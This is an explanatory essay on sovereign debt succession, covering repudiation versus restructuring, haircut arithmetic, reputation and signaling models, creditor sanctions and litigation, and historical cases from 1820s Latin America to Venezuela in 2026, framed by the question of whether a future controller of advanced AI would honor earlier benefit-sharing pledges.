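# Why Successor States Honor Their Predecessors' Debts, and Whether a New Controller of Advanced AI Would Do the Same

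## Inherited debts and the choice a successor faces

A successor is a state or government that takes over from another and inherits its obligations, including its debts. Revolutions, lost wars, independence and the merger or break-up of states produce successors. The new rulers usually had no part in the borrowing and gained little or nothing from it. The old regime has long since spent the money, sometimes on the army that fought the new rulers, and many of the lenders are foreigners with no vote.

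Lenders also cannot easily make a state pay. A creditor can sue a firm and eventually force it into bankruptcy, but no bankruptcy court has power over a state. Ams, Baqir and colleagues note in *Sovereign Default* that private creditors can enforce a state's bonds and loans in national courts only within the limits of sovereign immunity, the rule that shields states from one another's courts, and that lending governments do not normally sue at all. Most of a state's assets are inside its own borders, under the jurisdiction of its own courts. Yet only a minority of governments fail to meet their obligations in any given year, and Gill, in *Rethinking sovereign default*, calls the fact that most states repay the central puzzle of the field. Repayment by successors is even harder to explain, because they can object that someone else made the promise, an excuse ordinary debtors lack.

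The Soviet government repudiated the Tsar's debts in 1918. Iraq's new government had a similar opportunity after Saddam Hussein fell in 2003, and Iraqi politicians, campaign groups and senior American officials urged it to disown his debts. It negotiated instead, and in Gill's judgment this reduced the debt as much as non-payment would have, with much less harm to Iraq.

### From full payment to repudiation

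Suppose a successor inherits a debt of 100 units that is due today. The table shows what the successor might do and what the creditor would have afterwards.

| The successor's response | Its position on the debt | What the creditor has |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment | Accepts it | 100 today |
| Assumption | Takes on a debt that someone else contracted | A claim of 100 on a new debtor, worth 100 only if that debtor pays |
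| Rescheduling: 100 in five years, without interest | Accepts it but needs time | About 62 in today's money, if money earns 10% a year |
| Settlement at 60 | Offers 60 to close the matter | 60 today, and no further claim |
| Default | Accepts it but does not pay on the agreed terms | Nothing today, and a claim of 100 to hold or sell |
| Repudiation | Denies that it owes anything | Nothing today, and a claim that the debtor does not recognize |

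Default and repudiation both leave the creditor unpaid, but a government in default can still plead hardship, resume payment when times improve and offer a settlement without contradicting itself. A government that has repudiated a debt must first withdraw its claim that the debt is invalid. Ams and colleagues observe that governments usually avoid questioning whether their debts are valid, since repudiation does all the damage of an ordinary missed payment. Most of the repudiations they list from the past century or so followed a change of regime, including those of Russia, China after 1949 and Cuba in 1960.

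The haircut is the share of a claim's value that creditors lose in a settlement. Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sovereign Haircuts*, calculate it by comparing the present value of the payments that the creditor gives up with the present value of those that replace them:

haircut = 1 − (present value of new debt ÷ present value of old debt)

Present value is what a future payment is worth today, given what money could earn in the meantime. At 10% a year, 100 units due in five years are worth 100 ÷ 1.1⁵, or about 62, so the rescheduling in the table is a haircut of 38% even though the successor has promised the full original sum. At 5% a year, the haircut would be only 22%. Two people using different rates can therefore correctly report quite different losses on the same settlement, and creditors can report a heavy loss on a deal that the government calls full repayment.

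The same study covers 327 restructurings (exchanges of old debt for new debt on worse terms for the lender) between governments and private foreign creditors since 1815. The average haircut, or loss to creditors, was 42%, and the median was 38%. About half of the deals only stretched out the payments and left the face value alone. Creditors lost everything in just 10 cases. In about a dozen others they came out slightly ahead on paper, because a government desperate to avoid default had accepted a higher interest rate in return for more time. More than a third of the defaults took two or more restructurings to resolve, and the average loss over a whole default was 46%.

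These figures cover only governments that failed to pay as agreed, whether or not they were successors. A new government that kept paying the old bonds would not appear in them, so they cannot show how often successors honor inherited debts. They do show that total refusal is rare even among governments that default. They also show that lending to a shaky regime is risky, because the deepest losses came with wars, revolutions and the break-up of states, the events that create successors.

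The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The political economist Jerome Roos, whose work Gill reviews, sorts defaults by whether the debtor cooperates with its creditors and whether it wants to postpone the debt or reduce it. A debtor that cooperates will reschedule or restructure the debt, while one that does not may repudiate it or declare a moratorium, a unilateral halt to payments that does not necessarily deny the debt. Gill adds a type that fits none of these categories, the deliberate small shortfall. Each year in the 1920s, Germany paid France slightly less than it owed in reparations. The shortfall was too small to start a quarrel, and one historian thought it was probably a point of honor.

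### New governments and new states

Old debts can come under new control in two ways. In a change of government, the state remains the same legal person under new rulers, as in Russia in 1917 and Iraq in 2003. In a change of state, one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory, as when a colony becomes independent or a federation dissolves. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a revolution may remake every institution of a country and still leave it legally the same state. Waibel (2019), in *Decolonization and Sovereign Debt*, describes how the independence of colonies after the Second World War left the law on new states' debts divided between a theory of universal succession, under which debts pass to the new state, and a clean-slate theory, under which the new state starts free of them.

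A new government is legally presumed to remain bound by its state's debts. For new states, the 1983 Vienna Convention applies a rule of "equitable proportion", according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of State Property*. These rules do not explain why successors pay. The Convention never came into force, and *United Nations Conference on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* (1983) reports that the United States, Britain, France and West Germany all voted against it. Even when the duty to pay is undisputed, the creditor still has to collect.

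Three large cases differ in how close they come to such a duty. In 1790 the new United States voluntarily assumed debts that its member states had contracted for themselves, even though those states still existed. West Germany, which agreed to terms for prewar German debts in 1953, claimed to be the same state as the defeated Reich, so disowning the debts would have undermined that claim. Russia's connection to the debts it settled in 1997 was more distant. It presented itself as the continuation of the Soviet Union, which had repudiated the Tsarist bonds almost eighty years earlier, yet it paid France a sum to close the matter. If legal obligation explained why successors pay, the American union would have had the weakest reason of the three.

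### What a bond's price reveals

Most explanations of why successors pay are based on what lenders will do next, which depends on how governments borrow. Governments take loans from banks, other governments and institutions such as the World Bank, and they sell bonds. A bond is a promise to make fixed payments on fixed dates to whoever holds it. The holder can resell it, so its price changes from day to day. When bonds fall due, governments usually repay them by selling new ones rather than from taxes, so they return to lenders year after year.

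The yield of a bond is the return that a buyer would earn at today's price if every promised payment arrived. Take a bond that promises 105 units in one year, and lenders who want to earn 5% on average. If they have no doubts, they will pay 100 for it and the yield is 5%. Now suppose that they see one chance in ten of getting nothing. The average payment they can expect is 94.5, so they will pay only 90, and the yield (105 ÷ 90 − 1) jumps to 16.7%. If they think instead that trouble would end in a 40% haircut, they will pay 96, and the yield is 9.4%. In general, with C for the promised payment, p for the chance of trouble, h for the haircut that would follow and r for the return that lenders require:

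price = C × (1 − p × h) ÷ (1 + r)

A high yield can therefore reflect a likely small loss or an unlikely large one. Lenders also want extra return for bearing risk, and they pay less for bonds that are hard to resell. The formula leaves out both effects, so the losses it implies tend to be larger than those lenders expect.

To raise 100 units from the lenders who see one chance in ten of getting nothing, the government must promise to repay nearly 117 a year later, where a trusted borrower would promise 105. Creditworthiness is lenders' estimate of whether a borrower will be able and willing to pay. Willingness matters more with a state than with a firm because creditors can seize so little from a state. A borrower's reputation is the part of the estimate based on its past conduct. If the estimate falls far enough, the government loses market access, the ability to sell new bonds or obtain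 new loans on ordinary terms. Credit rating agencies publish their own estimates as letter grades. These grades themselves affect borrowing to some extent, because regulations or mandates forbid certain investors to hold bonds with poor grades.

Once a government has stopped paying its bonds, traders quote their price in cents per dollar of face value rather than as a yield. Venezuela, which defaulted in 2017, shows how much that price can depend on who governs. In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump’s Warships Trigger Rally in Defaulted Venezuelan Bonds* (2025) reported that speculators were bidding up the country's bonds on the theory that if President Nicolás Maduro fell, a friendlier government would quickly agree to repay part of the debt. American forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026. According to Octus' *Venezuela Sovereign Bonds Rise as Much as 10 Points to Low 40s*, one bond due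 in 2031 had stood at 17 cents a year earlier and at 32 cents on the last trading day before the raid; in the first session after it, traders quoted 40 to 42. The price rose even though Venezuela had made no payments and the bond contracts had not changed.

Buyers who want a 10% return would pay 40 cents for a certain settlement of 44 cents in a year, or for an even chance of 88 cents or nothing, so the price alone does not show which they expect. It also reflects both the government's willingness to pay and its means, and a government on good terms with Washington might pump more oil as well as be more willing to pay. Still, a jump of that size over one weekend is hard to explain unless investors believed that a change of leadership could affect how much they would be paid.

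The new leadership has so far offered a mixture of the responses in the table. On December 1, 2026, the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, whose government comes from the same political movement as Maduro's, told parliament that she wanted a friendly restructuring of a public debt of $237.5 billion, about 242% of the country's annual output. According to Infobae's *Venezuela busca un acuerdo con sus acreedores para reestructurar su deuda externa* (2026), she predicted that the process would open the way to between $10 billion and $17 billion from international institutions and other governments, which is at most about 7% of the debt. In the same speech, she refused to accept commercial debts that arose from corruption. An economist on the team of the opposition leader María Corina Machado went further, saying that a Machado government would audit the foreign debt to see whether it had a legitimate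 basis. In his view, an unelected government had no standing to restructure it.

Venezuela's total debt is in doubt. In January, BNN Bloomberg's *Venezuela debt rally belies complex creditor web, political quagmire* (2026) put it at more than $150 billion. Rocha (2026), in *Venezuela outlines debt load ahead of restructuring*, reports that analysts find the official figure exaggerated. Venezuela may be reporting a high figure as a tactic, because the larger the total, the smaller the share of each claim it can plausibly afford to pay.

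### Rival explanations

Rodríguez's promise of new loans fits the most familiar explanation of why successors pay, which is that they will need to borrow again, and lenders charge more or refuse when a government has repudiated old debts. Another explanation emphasizes creditors' power to hurt a successor in other ways, such as seizing its assets abroad, blocking its trade or denying it diplomatic recognition. A third view, contrary to both, is that successors are freer than they think, and that one with a good case against an old debt can refuse to pay it without lasting harm. The usual case is that the debt is "odious", meaning that it was taken on without the people's consent and against their interest.

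The same explanations bear on pledges to share the benefits of advanced AI. If governments or companies make such a pledge now, and another person or group ends up in control of the most capable systems, would any of these reasons for paying debts still apply to the new controller?

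## The view that paying old debts restores credit

Creditors can seldom collect from a state in court, but they can refuse to lend to it again. Alexander Hamilton appealed to the value of good credit when he argued for paying America's revolutionary debts, and economists later formalized the idea. In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) counted the loss of future credit among the most important penalties that private lenders can impose. This penalty would not deter a country that meant to borrow for some years and then never again. Such a country would repudiate its debts as soon as repayments exceeded new loans, and lenders who foresaw this would not lend to it.

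Eaton and Gersovitz thought that few countries are like that, because incomes rise and fall. They imagine a country that borrows when its crops fail and repays after good harvests. It repays because the crops may fail again, and if it refused, lenders would shut it out for good. The country could hold gold or build irrigation dams instead, but gold earns no interest, and creditors might seize any savings it kept abroad. (Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff later objected that a defaulter could buy insurance in advance, which would make the threat empty.)

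The threat of losing future credit also limits how much lenders can safely offer. The more a government owes, the more it gains by defaulting, while the harm from losing future credit stays the same. A well-informed lender stops at the level of debt where the gain equals the harm. This limit tends to be higher for a country whose income swings widely, since it has more use for credit. It may be lower for a fast-growing country, which might never need to borrow again once its loans fall due. Charging defaulters a higher interest rate is no substitute for refusing to lend, because a government that does not intend to pay has no reason to care about the rate.

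A successor that inherits a debt in good standing has the same reason to pay as its predecessor, even though it didn't take out the loans, because it would lose the same access to credit if it stopped. If the predecessor has already defaulted, a successor would pay the old debt only if doing so could restore its access to credit. In practice, most defaulters eventually pay something, and lenders return.

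### How lenders judge a government they cannot see into

Cole, Dow and English (1989; final version 1995), in *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt*, removed this difficulty by assuming that lenders do not know what kind of government they are dealing with. In their model a government is either patient or impatient, depending mainly on how secure its hold on power is. Both kinds care about their citizens' consumption only while they are in office, so a government that expects to fall soon gives little weight to later years. If both would value next year at 97% of this year when certain to stay in office, a government with a 98% chance of surviving the year gives next year a weight of about 0.95, and one with an 82.5% chance gives it about 0.80.

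Each year the government borrows, invests the money, receives the proceeds and decides whether to repay. Lenders can see a default, but they cannot see whether the government in office is patient or impatient, or when one kind replaces the other. Cole and colleagues focus on the case in which patient governments repay and impatient ones default, because an impatient government will probably be gone before losing access to credit hurts it much. Lenders can then infer from a default that the government is impatient, and they stop lending.

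They need not stay away forever, because governments change. Let δ be the probability that lenders give to a patient government being in office, x the yearly chance that a patient government gives way to an impatient one, and y the chance of the opposite change. If lenders learn nothing new during the year, their estimate moves to

next year's δ = δ(1 − x) + (1 − δ)y

Suppose x = 2% and y = 18%, which are invented figures. Just after a default, δ is zero. It rises to 18% after one year, 61% after five and 80% after ten, and approaches 90% in the long run. If lenders return once δ reaches 80%, exclusion lasts ten years. If politics is more settled and both chances are halved, exclusion lasts 21 years. Its length therefore depends on how often the country's politics changes as well as on how cautious lenders are. In Eaton and Gersovitz's framework, by contrast, lenders need some threat of exclusion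 to deter default, but its length is arbitrary above a certain minimum.

To keep the mathematics manageable, Cole and colleagues assume that no government changes type between taking out a loan and deciding whether to repay it. Their model therefore covers successors that inherit debts already in default, but not those that inherit loans on which payments are up to date.

### Why paying part of the debt can be enough

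A patient government that comes to power after a default wants to prove to lenders that things have changed, rather than wait ten years for them to guess it. The obvious way is to pay part of the old debt, which an impatient government would not do because the cost comes at once and the benefit comes later.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that market access is worth b = 5 a year to the government, starting next year, and that settling the old debt costs s today. Let β be the weight that the government gives to next year relative to this one. The future benefits are βb + β²b + β³b and so on, which add up to βb/(1 − β). Paying is worthwhile if

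s < βb ÷ (1 − β)

A patient government with β = 0.95 would pay up to 0.95 × 5 ÷ 0.05 = 95, while an impatient one with β = 0.80 would pay up to 0.80 × 5 ÷ 0.20 = 20.

| Cost of the settlement | Patient government | Impatient government | What lenders learn from the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pays | Pays | Nothing |
| 50 | Pays | Refuses | Which kind of government is in office |
| 100 | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

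The inequality does not include the size of the original debt, so a payment of 21 is enough to distinguish the two kinds of government whether the old regime owed 100 or 1,000. A larger payment would not give lenders any more information. Cole and colleagues conclude that lenders should accept the smallest payment that an impatient government would refuse to match. For the same reason, the required payment does not grow as unpaid interest accumulates. The successor has to pay a fixed part of the principal, whether the default happened five years ago or fifty.

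The inequality simplifies their model by assuming that both governments would use credit in the same way. In the full model, an impatient government would settle only to borrow as much as it could and then default on that loan too. If the new loan were worth 25 to it next year, it would pay at most 0.80 × 25 = 20 today, which happens to be the same limit.

A settlement can also be too small to restore credit. If impatient governments expect to lose power almost immediately, a tiny payment is enough to show that a government is patient. But when settling costs so little, even a patient government may be tempted to borrow heavily, default and settle again. Lenders then have no reason to lend again, because the payment doesn't show that the government will repay its next loan.

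Once lenders treat settlement as a signal of patience, a government can't signal patience by waiting. Patient governments settle as soon as they take office, so lenders conclude that any government still in default is impatient, however long ago the default took place. Exclusion ends when a patient government takes office and pays. If the chance of this is 18% a year, exclusion lasts between five and six years on average, but about one default in seven lasts more than ten. Countries that defaulted at the same time can therefore regain credit decades apart, even though lenders treat them by the same rule. A shortage of cash can add to the delay, because a government may need several years of exports to earn the foreign currency for the payment. Mexico regained international credit only in 1990, eight years after its default, and other Latin American countries that defaulted in the 1980s took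 even longer, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Sovereign debt interest rates and the odds of getting a better deal*.

Cole and colleagues note that an austerity program could serve as a signal instead of repayment, since it also requires sacrifice now for the sake of credit later. But repayment has the added advantage that lenders can charge less interest from the start, because they lose less from a default if a future successor pays part of the debt.

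### Settlements and new loans, 1820s to 1930s

The historical evidence in the 1989 draft comes from Latin America and the United States. Several newly independent Latin American countries borrowed in London in the 1820s and defaulted within a few years. Each had to settle with the old bondholders before it could borrow abroad again. The dates for the largest were as follows.

| Borrower | Default | Settlement | New foreign loans |
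|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 1826 | 1849 | 1853 |
| Venezuela | 1826 | 1859 | 1862–64 |
| Colombia | 1826 | 1861 | 1863 |
| Mexico | 1827 | 1886 | 1888–89 |
| Ecuador | 1826 | 1855 | 1904 |

Colombia, Venezuela and Ecuador were successor states in the strict sense. When their federation, Gran Colombia, broke up in the 1830s, they divided its debt of £6.75 million, with Colombia taking 50%, Venezuela 28.5% and Ecuador 21.5%. Colombia and Venezuela each reached an agreement with creditors in the 1840s, defaulted on it, and later reached another that reopened the market.

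In four of the five cases, new loans followed within about four years of a settlement that had taken decades to reach. Cole, Dow and English's *Default, Settlement, and Signalling* (1994) describes the same general pattern, in which countries return to the loan market soon after settling, though the length of their exclusion varies widely. The terms also fit the idea that a modest sum can be enough to restore credit. Peru gave its creditors new 3% bonds for part of the unpaid interest, canceled the rest, and borrowed £3 million four years later. Honduras, in default since the early 1870s, agreed in 1926 to pay £1.2 million over thirty years to clear more than £30 million of principal and interest, and obtained a new loan in 1928.

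Settling was much weaker evidence that a country would repay its next loans. Venezuela defaulted on its new bonds between 1864 and 1867. Lenders may have doubted Colombia too, since they bought £200,000 of its bonds in 1863 but left a £7.5 million issue unsold in 1866. The model can account for such later defaults, since an impatient government may have replaced a patient one. But this makes the model hard to refute, because almost any later default could be attributed to a change that nobody saw.

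The American evidence is stronger. In the early 1840s nine states stopped paying their bonds, many of them held by investors in London and Amsterdam. The lenders could do little to make them pay. Britain could not easily block trade with Indiana because goods could pass through New York, and the Foreign Secretary, Lord Palmerston, answered an appeal for help by saying that people bought foreign securities at their own risk. The Eleventh Amendment prevented bondholders from suing a state without its consent. Even so, seven of the nine eventually settled. *The Times* of London predicted in 1847 that Indiana's people would one day be "rich enough to buy a character" and would see that it was worth the cost.

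By mid-1849, after six of the states had settled, Pennsylvania's bonds sold in London at 80, against 33 a decade earlier. That rise alone is weak evidence about reputation, because bonds gain value when their holders expect payment. The federal government's bonds are a better test, because it had never defaulted and so had no old default to settle. In 1842 it could not find a single buyer in London for a new issue, but by 1849 its bonds sold for more than their face value. This recovery was probably due in part to lenders trusting American borrowers more after the states settled, although the financial crisis of the late 1830s had also passed.

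Minnesota shows how grudging a settlement could be. It defaulted in 1860 on bonds it had issued for its railroads, and amended its constitution to forbid payment without a popular vote. The state's supreme court struck down the amendment in 1881, and the legislature then settled at fifty cents on the dollar. Minnesota sold new bonds within a year, so if lenders were judging the character of its voters, a reluctant half payment was enough to satisfy them.

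In several cases, settling old debts did not soon lead to new loans. Costa Rica settled in 1885 and paid its new bonds for ten years without issuing any others, then defaulted twice more. It received new loans in 1911, when it let the bankers' representative collect its customs duties if it stopped paying. Cole and colleagues think this power, rather than the settlement, allowed it to borrow again. Peru defaulted again in 1876 and settled in 1890 by giving creditors shares in a company that owned its railways, but its national government did not borrow abroad until the 1920s. Ecuador waited almost half a century after its first settlement for a new loan, and in the meantime defaulted on the settlement bonds in 1868.

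Even in the cases that fit this view, the fact that states settled old debts before borrowing again does not prove that lenders learned anything from the payments. The order would be the same if the old bondholders could block new loans until they received something. This explanation is hard to apply to the American states only because their creditors had so few other ways to hurt them.

### Reputation as a running estimate

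In Cole and colleagues' model, a single payment takes a government from no credit to almost full credit. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018) makes the change gradual. In its model, a government is either trustworthy, meaning it cannot default, or an opportunist that defaults whenever that suits it. Each type can replace the other without lenders noticing. A government's reputation is the probability lenders assign to its being trustworthy, which they revise over time.

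Suppose that lenders initially see a 50% chance that the government is trustworthy, and that opportunists default in one year out of five (again, invented figures). After a year without a default, the probability rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 56%. After ten such years it is 90%, if the government has not changed. In this model, a country that has just defaulted can borrow immediately, but only a little and at high rates. As long as it keeps paying, its rates fall and it can borrow more, until it "graduates" and further good behavior no longer improves its terms.

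Amador and Phelan's model matches some facts that a model of complete exclusion misses, such as the high rates that recent defaulters pay on quite small debts. It explains why lenders reward a clean record, but leaves open why a successor that is free to default would want one. The model assumes that a trustworthy government must pay. Opportunists never pay back more than they borrow, and the trustworthy governments that come after them bear the cost. An opportunist is no better off with a good reputation than with a bad one, because it can borrow more but also owes more, and the two effects cancel out.

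Amador and Phelan's later paper, *Reputation and Partial Default* (2021), also casts doubt on the idea that any payment above a threshold is as good as any other. In its model, governments can choose among several haircuts, and larger ones damage reputation more and lead to higher interest rates afterwards. A larger haircut cancels more debt, so if it did no extra harm, every opportunist would choose the largest. A successor might therefore have good reason to offer more than the minimum.

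*Sovereign Default and Government Reputation* (Fourakis 2025, first circulated in 2022) questions whether default itself is what ruins a government's reputation. Using forecasts and the prices of insurance against default for 78 countries from 2010 to 2019, Fourakis finds that investors react to budget surprises. When a deficit exceeded its forecast by one percentage point of national output, the implied odds of a future default rose by about 2%, beyond the effect of the extra debt. He then builds a model with responsible and irresponsible governments and fits it mainly to Argentina. Lenders in the model put the chance that the government is responsible at 2.28% just before a default and 2.31% just after, because they have already learned nearly everything about its type from its heavy borrowing in earlier years. Responsible governments in the model borrow about a quarter less than they would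 if lenders could see their type.

If this is right, a successor that pays its predecessor's creditors while running large deficits will persuade few people. Fourakis also assumes, for simplicity, that a newly elected government is of the same type as the one it replaces, so it begins with the old government's reputation. Cole and colleagues likewise assume that lenders can't see changes of type, though they concede that lenders can see a revolution. The successors in this history were often visibly different from the regimes before them, and lenders had more evidence to judge them by than a payment.

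Recent data also suggest that exclusion from credit markets is seldom complete. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, examined 54,881 loans and bonds from private foreign creditors to 120 developing and emerging economies since 1970. Governments almost always kept some access to credit, even in years of outright default, but they depended on a narrower set of creditors. Dias, Richmond and Westfahl (2024), in *Duration of Capital Market Exclusion*, found that defaulters regain market access immediately under lenient definitions of access, but only after several years under strict ones.

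In the worked example, b should therefore be the difference between ordinary credit and the reduced credit a defaulter keeps. If that difference is worth 2 a year rather than 5, the patient government would pay at most 38 instead of 95, and the impatient one at most 8. Repayment could still distinguish the two governments, but reputation would justify much smaller payments.

### What should happen if the view is right

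If paying old debts restores credit, states should settle those debts before they can borrow again on ordinary terms. The nineteenth-century record mostly fits this prediction, but the same sequence would occur if creditors could block new loans until they were paid.

If paying old debts restores credit, news of a settlement should lower yields on new bonds and on debts that the settlement does not cover. Yields on the old bonds are a poor test, since those bonds will gain value in any case. A fall in yields would be most informative if the settlement surprised lenders and the country's finances had not otherwise improved.

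Successors that need loans should also settle sooner. Under the inequality, a patient government would pay at most 38 to settle an old claim if market access were worth 2 a year, and at most 57 if it were worth 3. It would therefore settle a claim for 50 only in the second case. Planning railways or having to finance a war could raise the value of access by that much. Mexico fits this prediction, since it borrowed £8.7 million in 1888 and 1889, partly for railways, soon after it settled.

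The Latin American countries that defaulted in the 1930s do not fit this view well. They settled in the 1940s and 1950s, but apparently did not regain access to private lenders by doing so. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the American government's Export-Import Bank had begun lending to the region before many of the settlements. Cole and colleagues raise the possibility that settling allowed these countries to borrow more from official lenders. If so, the countries were paying private bondholders to satisfy governments and international institutions, which had their own reasons for caring about old debts.

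## The view that creditors' power makes successors pay

Some economists think that nearly all lending to states depends on the kind of pressure that official lenders may have put on Latin America in the 1940s and 1950s. *Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff 1989) concludes that, under fairly general conditions, a small country cannot borrow on its reputation for repayment alone, and that lenders need direct sanctions, meaning penalties other than the loss of future credit.

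### Why the threat to stop lending may be empty

Eaton and Gersovitz argue that a country repays after good harvests so that it can borrow when a later harvest fails. Bulow and Rogoff object that the country could instead save the money for bad years.

Lenders always limit how much a country may owe. Suppose the limit is 100, interest is 5%, and a run of bad harvests has just brought the country to the limit. A year later it owes 105. It could pay down the debt in good years and borrow again in bad ones. Or it could default now, give up borrowing forever and pay into a foreign fund that also earns 5%, always keeping the balance at 100 minus the debt it would otherwise have had. The table shows both plans over two good harvests and two bad ones. A minus sign means the country receives money.

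| Year | Harvest | Repays: net payment to lenders | Debt at year's end | Defaults: payment into the fund | Fund at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 45 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | Good | 43 | 20 | 38 | 80 |
| 3 | Bad | −59 | 80 | −64 | 20 |
| 4 | Bad | −16 | 100 | −21 | 0 |

In year 1, the country that repays hands over 105 and borrows back 60, a net payment of 45. The defaulter puts 40 into the fund. By year 3 the fund has grown from 80 to 84 and the defaulter withdraws 64, while the country that repaid gets 59 from its lenders. The defaulter has 5 more to spend every year, good or bad, and can start the cycle again after year 4. The 5 is a year's interest on the 100 it never repaid.

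The trick works best when the debt is at its highest. A country that defaulted when it owed only 60 would have less to put aside, so its fund would run out the next time it had several bad harvests in a row.

Lenders who foresaw this would not let the debt reach 100. But a ceiling of 50 is no safer, because the country would default on reaching it and gain 2.5 a year. The same is true of every ceiling above zero, so lenders who can punish default only by refusing future loans should never lend.

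A savings fund cannot replace every kind of loan, because lenders sometimes accept smaller repayments after a poor harvest and a bank deposit offers no similar relief. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) explains how the argument deals with this. The defaulting country uses the money it would have repaid as collateral for an insurance contract, under which it pays premiums in good years and receives payouts in bad ones. Since the insurer holds the country's money from the start, it doesn't need to trust the country.

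Several economists have attacked the argument because it requires the country to trust the insurer, or whoever manages its fund. A foreign bank might feel free to cheat a known defaulter, and the old lenders might try to seize the deposit. In a model by Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright, the original lender offers to pardon the defaulter if it defaults on any new partner, which scares new partners away.

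Politics can also drain the fund. Manuel Amador pointed out that where rival parties take turns in power, a government has little reason to save, because its rivals might spend the money. It spends everything and so will need credit in the next bad year. Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, note that this answers Bulow and Rogoff but still depends on a default damaging a country's credit for a long time. Amador's argument applies best to parties that expect to return to office. A successor that has abolished its rivals can save with more confidence, so the threat of losing credit should worry it less.

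### Whether distrust spreads

Harold Cole, who helped to devise the signaling model in the previous section, and Patrick Kehoe replied to Bulow and Rogoff without disputing that the fund was safe. Panizza and colleagues describe Cole and Kehoe's 1998 model as one in which honest governments always repay, "normal" ones sometimes do not, and outsiders can't tell them apart. If the government deals only with lenders, the fund still makes default attractive. Cole and Kehoe therefore add a second relationship, for example with workers who must decide how far to rely on the government's promises. These workers trust the government less after they see it default, and its foreign fund can't restore their trust, though it can replace a loan.

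In the example above, default brings in an extra 5 a year. If the workers' distrust costs the government 6 a year, it will repay. If the distrust costs only 3, lenders can still safely lend 60, because default on 60 would gain the country just 3. In general, if a default costs the country k a year and the interest rate is r, then

largest safe debt = k ÷ r

The formula is the same whether k comes from distrustful workers or seized ships, so the two sides agree on more than they seem to. They disagree about what people outside the loan market learn from a default. Bulow and Rogoff assume that these people don't change their behavior toward the government. Cole and Kehoe assume that workers, investors or depositors take the default as evidence of how the government will treat them.

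That second assumption is more plausible for an established government than for a revolutionary one. A government that refuses to pay for the weapons its predecessor used against the people may look more trustworthy to its supporters, even if it looks less trustworthy to foreign investors. Cole and Kehoe's reply therefore gives a successor a reason to pay only if the people whose trust it needs identify with the creditors or fear similar treatment.

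The loss of credit also adds little in the models that economists fit to data. Gelpern and Panizza report that in a standard version, a direct loss of output after default can support a debt of 53% of one quarter's output. Adding the loss of credit raises this to 59%, or about 15% of a year's output, which is still less than many governments owe. These figures are limited evidence about real governments, though, because economists choose the size of the output loss partly to make the model match the record of debts and defaults. Countries tend to default when their economies are already shrinking, and nobody has yet shown that default itself causes such a loss.

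### What foreign creditors can take

Creditors who can hurt a country still have to bargain with it. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff treat repayment as a negotiation that either side can reopen. Suppose creditors can seize a cargo that is worth 20 to the country but that they could sell for only 4. Any payment between 4 and 20 leaves both sides better off than a seizure, and the more patient side will get the better deal. Threatening to sink the cargo would gain the creditors nothing, since they would rather sell it. Bulow and Rogoff likewise find that harsher penalties may be useless to lenders. A rise in world interest rates can even help the debtor, because it makes lenders more impatient to be paid.

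The size of the debt hardly matters in such a negotiation. If the creditors can extract 12, they will get about 12 whether the country owes 100 or 1,000. Forgiving a tenth of the debt therefore costs them almost nothing and does the debtor little good. The settlement inequality in the previous section does not include the size of the debt either, so when a successor settles a huge claim for a small sum, either explanation could be right. The sum depends on the creditors' power over the country in this explanation and on the government's patience in the earlier one.

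Creditors must also want to use their power. Panizza and colleagues cite a calculation by Bulow and Rogoff that disrupting about 9% of a country's trade would cost it more than paying 5% of its foreign debt. But a blockade also deprives the creditors' own country of trade. Lenders who gain nothing from a penalty may not bother to impose it, so the threat is more believable when they can keep what they take.

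For most of the history of sovereign lending, creditors could seize very little. Courts gave foreign states almost complete immunity until the middle of the twentieth century, so a bondholder's best hope was to persuade his own government to put pressure on the debtor. The United States in 1976 and Britain in 1978 opened their courts to suits over foreign states' commercial dealings, and American judges later ruled that issuing bonds is a commercial activity. Since then, creditors have found it fairly easy to win judgments but hard to collect on them. Panizza and colleagues describe several attempts to collect.

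Elliott Associates, an investment fund, bought defaulted Panamanian debt at a large discount and sued for the full amount. It won court orders against the American assets of the state telephone company, which Panama was about to sell, and another order that would have interfered with a large issue of new bonds. Panama paid $71 million, nearly the whole claim, because the sale and the bond issue were each worth roughly ten times as much. Elliott then did much the same to Peru. A court in Brussels ordered Euroclear, a company that passes payments on to bondholders, to hold back the interest on bonds from Peru's earlier restructuring. Peru paid about $56 million to avoid missing a deadline and defaulting on all of those bonds.

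Argentina had less to lose. By late 2004 its creditors had filed almost 140 lawsuits over its 2001 default, and one creditor had won a judgment for $725 million. Creditors tried to seize diplomatic buildings, the postal service's accounts and $105 million in central bank reserves, but the courts refused every time. American courts later blocked Argentina's payments to its other bondholders, and a new government settled with the remaining creditors in 2016. The Democratic Republic of Congo settled with one creditor for about 37% of a court judgment, just before it cleared its arrears to the International Monetary Fund and became eligible again for loans from official lenders.

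Panama, Peru and Congo all paid when a creditor could obstruct something they badly wanted at the time. But these are famous cases, and many creditors who held out for full payment received nothing. Panizza and colleagues add that some debtors may have settled because they didn't want to defy a court while they were rebuilding their record as borrowers, which is a reputational motive. Overall, they find only limited support for foreign sanctions or exclusion from credit as the reason states pay. The fact that sanctions are rare is weak evidence against this explanation, since a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. But Panizza and colleagues find better support for explanations based on the harm a default does at home.

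### Creditors who vote, lend or own the banks

Suppose a country has 100 taxpayers and a debt of 1,000, so that repayment costs each taxpayer 10. Foreigners hold 280 of the debt, and 60 of the taxpayers hold 12 each. Default would save each of these 60 people 10 in taxes but cost them 12 in bonds. They are a majority and vote to repay, so the foreigners also collect their 280. If ten rich residents held the whole domestic share instead, the other 90 would each gain 10 from default and would outvote them. The majority would also favor default if foreigners bought enough of the debt to leave the 60 with only 9 each.

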